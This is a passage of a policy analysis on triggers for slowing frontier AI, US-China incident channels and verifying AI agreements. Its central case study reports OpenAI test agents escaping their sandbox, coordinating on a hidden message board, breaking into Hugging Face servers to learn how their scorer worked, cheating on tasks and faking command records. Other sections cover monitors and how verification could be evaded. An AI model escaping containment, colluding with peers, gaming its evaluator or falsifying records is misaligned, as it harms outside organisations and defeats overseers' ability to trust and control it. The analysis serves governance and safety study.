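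The proposed wait would gain a few months, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. An agency could lengthen it, but companies would resist each extension more strongly. elifland and romeo consider a cap on the share of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research about as good as the wait, or slightly better. The cap would slow research immediately, while the wait would have more effect later, once AI does more of the research. Ideally, they would combine the two.

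Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement) by a year. They think this would most likely still be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

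### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The extra time had already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Separately, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

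Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed the run but continued its research, so when pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever methods it has found in the meantime.

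Outsiders have little way of checking the dates. However, Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even that sceptical newsletter accepts that the company probably postponed something. The prospectus is evidence of the delay, but a rival government cannot learn from it how long the run would otherwise have waited.

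### Four levels of agreement with China

The September essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China. The first is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause. Amodei hoped that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, might agree on the weapons ban when they met in September. *Silly* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) quotes him as saying that a joint speed limit was "going to be very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep advancing. The post argues that even the first level is naive, since the United States might not detect a violation until China used the weapon.

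Amodei's precedent for the speed limit is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to limit their long-range missiles. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, thinks the comparison fails on verification, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Sinha adds that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance.

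That is a strong objection to a limit on the *rate* of self-improvement. The waiting period that Amodei proposed two months later is easier to check, because an inspector needs to know only when each model finished training and which models the company has since used for research, not how fast the research is going. But the inspector would have to work inside the company, so satellites could not do the job.

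Sinha also applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning, the cost of losing control and how sure the players are that the prize exists, the model produces four situations:

- both players pause;
- both race;
- both would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat;
- the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

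Sinha reads Amodei as assuming the last of these situations and wanting export controls on chips to hold China back. In the model, however, that situation ends when the laggard comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not change that belief. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China would do more for an agreement than the export controls would.

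The essay may also have made talks harder. China's state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic*. A policy adviser argued in a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger".

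The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States while American companies waited. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Lifland is right that the proposed wait would delay automated AI research by two months, that delay would use up a sixth to a third of such a lead. The delay to white-collar automation could use up more than half of a six-month lead.

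But Chinese developers would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American developers and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models, for instance by training on their output. It concludes that if the United States restricted the use of AI in AI research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That argument is weaker if export controls fail, an objection Parrack considers.

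A treaty would also have to specify whether a new model is compared with the best in the world or with its developer's own best earlier model. If only models that beat the best in the world must wait, a Chinese company several months behind would almost never be affected. That might make China more willing to sign the treaty and the US Congress less willing to accept it. Under the second standard, every developer would have to wait, including those that are only catching up.

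### Who decides what the rule covers

For now, Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier and what counts as safety work. The second decision is probably harder to check. A new model that finds a fault in the company's training software may be doing security work, but it may also make the next training run cheaper. Research on monitoring AI agents can also make those agents more useful. A company under pressure could classify a lot of work as exempt without telling an obvious lie.

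According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. His essay does not require anyone to check the 14 days or to record which research jobs used the new model, though such a record would be a sensible minimum for a law or treaty. The newsletter adds that he names no bill text, sponsor or congressional committee for the speed limit, so legislators have no definition to examine yet.

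### Too weak, or too convenient for the leaders

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks making them that small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

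The commentator Zvi calls Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate" and asks Amodei whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's answer matters for a treaty because he has three reasons for rejecting a pause, and China's participation would address only one, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. The other two are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. If he would still oppose a pause that China had joined, he does not want to reach his own fourth level.

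Other critics think the plan would protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that frontier labs with many lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who could block it. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, though he leaves the design open.

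The objection about incumbents is stronger against mandatory tests and embedded evaluators than against a waiting period. Tests and evaluators cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so they are a greater burden on the small one. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups but not a new lab that is close to catching up. If a waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, however, the leader waits while its competitors catch up, and 60 to 90 days is a large share of a lead of a few months. A company that wanted a law to protect its position would have little reason to ask for a waiting period unless it expected to fall behind.

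## AI incidents, the US-China communication channel and emergency plans

An agreement can give evaluators a waiting period before anything goes wrong, and it can also respond to incidents that have already happened, such as an AI system breaking out of a test. Rival governments may accept an incident trigger more easily than one based on benchmark scores, because an attack on a real company is harder to dispute. The best case for judging this idea is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Amodei later cited the break-in as a reason to slow AI down.

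### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had turned off safeguards that would have lowered their scores and tried to cut the test machines off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) escaped through flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software. They then found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

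OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert led to agents that were using the server to swap messages and probe the network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | OpenAI's incident responders, then the server software's maker |
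| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible | Law enforcement and the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack with its own test | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part | Everyone else |

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing two days later. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July to report its own agents, nine days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after a team at OpenAI first saw agents on the internet. By then, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to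 a faster response.

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

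The agents were trying to pass a test in which an estimated 30–40% of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They realised that this was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, partly to help their "peers". About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, although all the fakes the investigators found were small trials.

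### More a failure of behaviour than a jump in capability

The break-in is weaker evidence of a capability jump than it looks. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores roughly 161 on the ECI. The trend through the 13 records up to June predicts a score of about 163 for early July. If the research model scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, a trigger based on the trend would not have fired.

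But an index scores one model at a time, and these agents worked as a group. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a very long time, would probably not have done several things the group did. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Evaluators who test one copy of a model for a few hours could miss what a large group can do, so a treaty's tests should include large groups of agents running for as long as developers actually run them.

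OpenAI was testing its models because it already suspected they were good at hacking, but it had not expected them to attack an outside company. Its training may have partly caused this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

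A list of tripwire capabilities would therefore have missed the most worrying part. Leaving a test environment, coordinating with other agents without permission and falsifying records are behaviors rather than capabilities, so an agreement would have to list them separately.

The investigation leaves important gaps. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how OpenAI handled the warnings. The three researchers could not run the research model themselves, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

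### Would an incident trigger have come too late?

That depends almost entirely on the threshold. The table uses the dates on which OpenAI itself had the relevant information.

| Possible threshold | Date met | Relative to the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | About 26 May | 46 days before |
| Agents use a hidden message board to probe the network | 27 June | 14 days before |
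| Agents take administrator control of an internal system | 5 July | 6 days before |
| A developer finds that its agents have harmed an outside organisation | 20 July | 9 days after |

The lowest threshold would have given plenty of warning. It would also cause many false alarms, but these would be tolerable if the only duty were to send a short notice, as in the health regulations. The notice might also have helped inside OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July. However, a company that must report whatever it detects has a reason to detect less, so the agreement would also have to require monitoring.

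Existing laws set a far higher threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, and excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. An official at California's emergency office told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

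| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nobody was hurt, and it is unclear whether the fourth category applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The same definition |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure | The duties cover models on the market, and the main model never was |

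Arnold and Llerena would ask instead whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a high-risk field, or reveals a safety failure. They reason that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer without an investigation, so a law should not require proof of deception for the first report. They suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller account. This two-stage reporting would also suit a treaty, and their first criterion could cover a capability jump that had harmed nobody.

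Even a low threshold only works if people can catch agents misbehaving. In July the agents tried hard to fool an automated scorer but put less effort into avoiding humans. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If later models hide from their developers, the first sign could be the harm itself. Incident triggers are useful for failures that companies notice, but they can't replace tests done beforehand.

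### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Two months after the break-in, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed it to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, the weekend before the summit. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* links the proposal to worries about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. A model that suddenly becomes much more capable but has not yet done any damage does not clearly fit any of these categories.

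The two governments described the agreement in nearly identical terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", put the exchange "in November", and referred to "AI incidents". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence". The difference probably reflects Trump's preferred name more than a dispute about scope, but a treaty would need one defined term.

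Neither government has said what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it. The Hugging Face case shows why all three details matter.

| Undefined | What would have been unclear in July |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Whether one American lab's agents attacking a private platform concerned China at all |
| Who reports | Whether OpenAI had to tell its government, and which official would then tell Beijing |
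| How soon | Whether the clock started on 26 May, 5 July or 20 July |
| What the message contains | Whether to describe software flaws that a rival could exploit before anyone had fixed them |
| What follows | Whether OpenAI had to stop using the research model, which it did by its own choice on 25 July |

The channel grew out of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during September's trade talks. Trade officials meet often and can reach their leaders quickly, but they are less likely to know whether a test result is alarming, so each side would need a technical agency on call. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit also sped up work on military crisis communications. Those could matter as much as the AI channel if one side mistook runaway AI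 agents for an attack by the other.

CBS News reports that Trump said the United States would not put the brakes on AI. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump later said that they had discussed AI only briefly, and mostly his new name for it.

The White House Accord of the same month does not fill the gap, because none of its listed commitments requires a company to pause training, even if an auditor finds a jump. The listed commitments also don't oblige companies to give the government the information it would need to warn Beijing through the channel.

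### What the November exchange produced

Bessent set out what he expected on 10 November. The two sides would share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

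Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, saying the technology "may be too super". This was a real change from September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would agree on them or how they would apply. Xi's position was more modest. He wanted stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

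The public result was an intention to reach an agreement. The two leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. But relations over technology remained tense. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

### Plans made before a crisis

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding capability thresholds to this system. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

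In the prevention phase of their proposal, regulators would require each developer to publish if-then commitments like those Karnofsky described, along with the tests behind them. In the monitoring phase, the developer would run those tests at set intervals. A voluntary Chinese framework, released in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, already has a similar structure. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protections and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

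The proposal's great advantage is that it would not require a new institution. Its thresholds also resemble those that the EU and some American states expect developers to set, so China and the United States could at least exchange notices in a similar form. But Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They concentrate on preventing an emergency, while a capability jump that has already happened calls for someone with the power to respond. China's current rules also require security assessments mainly for services offered to the public, so a model that a company uses only for its own research might not be assessed, as in Europe.

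Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect governments to agree on little about AI until a crisis forces them to. The United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights. A crisis could weaken that resistance, as the Chernobyl disaster weakened resistance to nuclear safety rules. Their paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, therefore recommends that diplomats write "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance, with red lines already in the text and separate parts that governments could adopt quickly.

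They also want national AI safety institutes to have formal crisis powers, and governments to define in advance the conditions that trigger emergency decisions. These domestic triggers would settle who can act in London or Washington, but one government's trigger would not bind another. The plan also includes shutdown procedures and other technical tools. Better preparation like this would have helped Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

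Preparing treaty text takes few resources and would save weeks, so the proposal is sensible even for governments that expect no crisis. But it assumes that a crisis would lead governments to adopt the text, which is less certain. The Hugging Face break-in was the clearest AI incident so far, and it was followed by a US-China communication channel without rules. A worse incident might lead to more, but Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises have not reliably led to good governance. A capability jump may also cause no visible crisis until it is too late to use the treaty.

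The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued the Venice statement in September 2024 with the support of prominent Chinese experts including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Without relying on a crisis, the statement called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The body would learn from registration which models exist, and a tripwire would give it a reason to call a meeting at once. The statement leaves the thresholds and voting rules to governments, and because it comes from experts, neither the US nor the Chinese government has to follow it.

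### One invented jump, hour by hour

Suppose an American company finishes testing a new model at nine on a Monday morning. The model scores nine points higher on the ECI than the recorded forecast and does research in a day that would take the company's staff a month. The table traces this case through the procedures that existed in early December 2026.

| Hour | What happens | Who can act | Where authority is missing |
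|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The test results arrive | The company | Nobody outside knows |
| 12 | Staff begin using the model to design its successor | The company, under its own policy | No agreement requires a wait |
| 24 | Embedded evaluators see the results | They can warn the company and perhaps publish | They cannot order a stop |
| 36 | The company calls the White House | Officials can ask for a pause | The Accord has no pause clause |
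| 48 | A rumour reaches Beijing, which asks about it through the new channel | American officials can reply | They have no stated duty to, and a jump may not count as an incident |
| 60 | China raises its alert level | It can restrict Chinese companies | It has no power over the American model |
| 72 | Agents running the model break into a foreign company's server | The company can shut them down | Reporting laws may not apply, or may allow 15 days |
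| 96 | Washington tells Beijing that the model is under control | Chinese leaders can believe it or not | No joint body can examine the model |

Throughout the four days, only the company has a clear right to stop the model. The US government might stretch its general emergency powers to cover the case, but lawyers would still be working out how while the model was helping to build the next one. This gap in authority matters most from hour 12 to hour 36, because evaluators know of the jump by the middle of that period, nothing has gone wrong yet, and a short pause would cause little disruption.

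The plans would close some of these gaps. With the powers Chatham House proposes, a national institute could order a pause at hour 36. If the company also had to notify the institute within a day, the order could come at hour 24. The Venice body would have the model on its register from the start, and could tell China about the jump before China heard the rumour. But neither country could make the other pause, even with all the plans in force.

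If the company were Chinese, officials in Beijing could probably stop the model sooner, because they have more direct control over their companies. But American officials would be in a worse position than Chinese officials were in the example, because they would have no evaluators inside the company and might know nothing for weeks.

### Acting alone on suspicion

A government that can't get an answer might attack instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, so no state has much to gain from trying. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, move on to open cyberattacks, and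 eventually bomb data centres. To keep the threat stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities and become more open about their projects.

The proposal is right that data centres are vulnerable and that a state that believed its survival was at stake would consider sabotage even if a treaty forbade it. The "protective actions" in MIRI's draft treaty rest on the same logic. As an emergency trigger, however, sabotage has no agreed indicator or threshold, and each state would decide for itself when to act. An intelligence service would also have to infer a capability jump from indirect evidence, whereas satellites can detect a missile launch.

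An example with invented numbers shows the danger of attacking a rival's AI project on the basis of warning signs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has made a dangerous jump, and that worrying signs, such as a sudden move of staff to a secret project, appear in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones. After seeing the signs, a government should put the chance of a dangerous jump at only about 17%, so roughly five attacks in six would hit a harmless project. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to about 46%, which means that more than half of attacks would still hit a harmless project.

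Sabotage may also fail, because a company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and its researchers will remember how they built it. An attack that delayed one training run by a month could persuade the other government to hide the next one, which would make the signs even less reliable.

Accidents could also be mistaken for deliberate attacks. From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence of a sophisticated attack by AI agents but did not know who had sent them. The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, officials could easily have taken the attack for American sabotage and struck back. The new channel could be most useful in such cases, even without an agreed measure of capability. The American government would only have to report quickly that the agents had escaped from a test and that their developer was shutting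 them down. In July it could not have sent that message until OpenAI knew about the escape, nine days after the break-in began.

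## How rival states could check that a trigger has been met

In the hypothetical case of the American model, Washington told Beijing on the fourth day that the model was under control, and Beijing had no way to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival governments could check such claims, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews. Inspectors would have to confirm a developer's declarations, such as which models it trained and how they scored. They would also have to confirm that the developer had done no undeclared work, either at a known data centre or at a hidden one.

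Baker and colleagues' plan covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It could therefore support a trigger based on large training runs, but would not detect a jump that came from a few hundred chips or from a better way of prompting an old model.

### Six layers of verification

The plan has six layers. Each could verify compliance alone if governments built it fully, and each would cover for weaknesses in the others.

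| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The software and data a chip uses | Basic versions are common, but not ones that would withstand a hostile state | A supplier builds in a secret weakness |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers still have to design or find suitable devices | A developer disguises its traffic as declared work |
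| Analog sensors | Physical signs such as power use | Both the sensors and the analysis need development | A developer supplies false code and data that fit the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Could start soon | Only a few loyal people know |
| Interviews | What staff say under questioning | Could start soon | Staff lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Messages, documents and secret sources | Already in use | Other countries cannot check the evidence |

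Checks at the chip layer could give the most precise results. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved software. Confidential Computing runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and can produce a signed record of which code ran. But China would have to trust chips that an American company designed, so Baker and colleagues want a method for scanning a chip and comparing its layout with the published design.

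Taps and sensors sit outside the chip, so both governments could examine them before use, and some versions would work with existing hardware. A check based on sensors might go like this:

1. The developer declares its training runs and saves copies of each model along the way.
2. Inspectors re-run short stretches of the training on a small computer cluster that both sides trust.
3. They compare the results with the saved copies.
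4. They use power readings to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total, and check that the declared work accounts for it.

MIRI's earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calls the last step compute accounting, which means showing that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, which provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run needs 100,000 chips for four months, or 288 million chip-hours. Inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the year's chip-hours to rule out one such run. If training became three times as efficient, they would have to account for about 99%.

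The three layers that rely on people are the easiest to start, but automation will weaken whistleblowing and interviews. If each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 300 staff would have a 95% chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 staff would have about a 40% chance. A company that used AI systems to do most of its research would have fewer people who could report it, and a trigger for recursive self-improvement is meant to detect that kind of automation.

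The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is fairly optimistic about timing, and lists the amount, use and location of compute among the things governments could verify now or in the near future. Baker and colleagues, however, expect that states could probably evade the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The MIRI survey also found that most methods need years of work, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. This is its most useful point for an early agreement, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in.

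Some preparation could begin without a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for rapid capability growth. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing verification methods on export controls, where they would be useful even if no AI agreement followed.

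### What a rival could confirm about each indicator

| Indicator | Main method | What a rival could confirm | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Inspectors count the chips and watch the exits | Declared chips are still in place | What the chips are computing |
| Training or ordinary use | Slow connections between groups of chips, or re-running samples of work | Known chips have not carried out a large training run | Most code and customer data |
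| Test results on a secret model | Agreed tests in a sealed part of a chip | The score belongs to the declared model | The model's weights |
| Pace of internal research | Resident inspectors, interviews and compute records | Roughly how fast the developer is improving its models | Little, unless inspectors work under strict limits |
| Incidents | Comparing the victim's records with the developer's | Whose agents were responsible | Software flaws that nobody has fixed |

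**Chips.** A chip could also reveal its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from at most 300 kilometres away. The MIRI survey warns that someone who extracted the chip's private key, the secret code that identifies it, could send the answers from elsewhere.

The register also has to be complete. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), seven of eight proposals for verifying AI agreements include a register of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without those inspections, a state could keep new chips off the register from the day they were made.

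States could rule out a large training run by slowing the connections between groups of chips. In the MIRI survey's example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. They can still send text to customers, but they can't efficiently send the much larger updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not access to the code.

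Limiting connection speeds is becoming less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but nobody has worked out how slow connections must be to prevent frontier training while still allowing other heavy computing.

The line between training and ordinary use is also unclear. Somala explains in *Ban the H20* that reasoning models can generate high-quality data, which developers then use to train stronger models. A data centre could appear to be only answering users' questions while producing training data for the next model.

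A rival could check a secret model's test score without getting a copy of the model. The developer could give inspectors a hash of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. Both sides would approve a test program, which would run in a sealed part of the chip and release only the score and the hash of the model it tested. If that hash matched the one the inspectors held, the score would belong to the declared model. Compute accounting would help inspectors check whether the developer had declared all its large models.

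According to the MIRI survey, current chips are probably not secure enough for this procedure to work against a well-resourced state. The procedure would also prove only that the test was genuine, and could not reveal an ability that the testers failed to bring out. Baker and colleagues note that verifying a score does not show whether the rule itself addresses the danger.

The pace of internal research is the hardest indicator to check without exposing secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and use AI agents to search company records for possible violations. Such inspections would probably reveal far more than a test score, but a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory would also learn a lot about how to build better models. An AI system like the one Scher suggests for searching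 code could limit what the inspector sees, but neither government has one that the other would trust.

The MIRI survey also suggests designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an agreement. Such refusals would be valuable if AI did most of the research, and the survey says that building them into the models of its time was probably feasible with a few years of work. However, the Hugging Face agents knowingly broke the rules, which is a reason to doubt this approach.

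When the trigger is an incident such as a cyberattack, confirming the attack is easier than identifying its source, as Hugging Face found in July. A rival government could identify the source by comparing the victim's records with the developer's. Both sides could keep unfixed software flaws out of the shared report. Requiring the developer to preserve its records from the first warning would give it less chance to remove evidence.

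### How much changes during a check

If capability rises by r points a year and a check takes T days, capability will rise by r × T/365 points before anyone acts. The table uses the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year and twice that pace.

| Time from first sign to decision | Rise at 14 points a year | Rise at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 77 days, the length of METR's study at Anthropic | 3.0 | 5.9 |
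| 90 days | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 112 days, from the suspected crossing of Anthropic's threshold to METR's report | 4.3 | 8.6 |

The worked example for Mythos Preview used a trigger set three points above the forecast. At the old pace, capability would rise by more than three points during a 90-day check, while inspectors were still deciding whether the trigger had been met. At twice that pace, it would rise by almost seven points, which is more than Mythos Preview's whole departure from the trend. As with the IAEA's goals for timely detection, the time allowed for a check has to depend on how fast the danger grows.

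Compute limits must also leave enough time to catch a developer that breaks them. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, applies a concept from the Iran nuclear deal, where breakout time was how long Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned the limits. For AI, it would be the time a developer needed to get from the permitted amount of training to a dangerous model. Suppose the danger starts at 10^27 FLOP and the developer has 100,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day. If training must stop at 10^26 FLOP, a developer that ignored the limit would need another 104 days, just enough time for a 90-day check. If the limit is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer would need only 58 days, which is too short for that check.

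Governments therefore need to act provisionally, before they have proof. How much evidence they should require depends on the cost of each mistake. If C is the cost of pausing a harmless model and H is the harm from letting a dangerous one continue, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds

C / (C + H).

If missing a real jump would be nine times worse than pausing needlessly, a pause is justified once the chance of a real jump exceeds 10%. A government that insisted on being 95% sure would treat a needless pause as 19 times worse than a missed jump. That standard might be reasonable for a permanent ban on a model, but hardly for a pause of a few weeks.

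A sensible procedure would require more evidence as the measures became more burdensome. After one credible sign, the developer would have a day to file the model's hash and secure its records. If a dangerous jump still looked more than 10% likely after a week, the developer would stop using the model for AI research for 30 days. Inspectors would run sealed tests during the pause, and the parties would extend it only if the results supported doing so. A full study of the company could continue during the pause.

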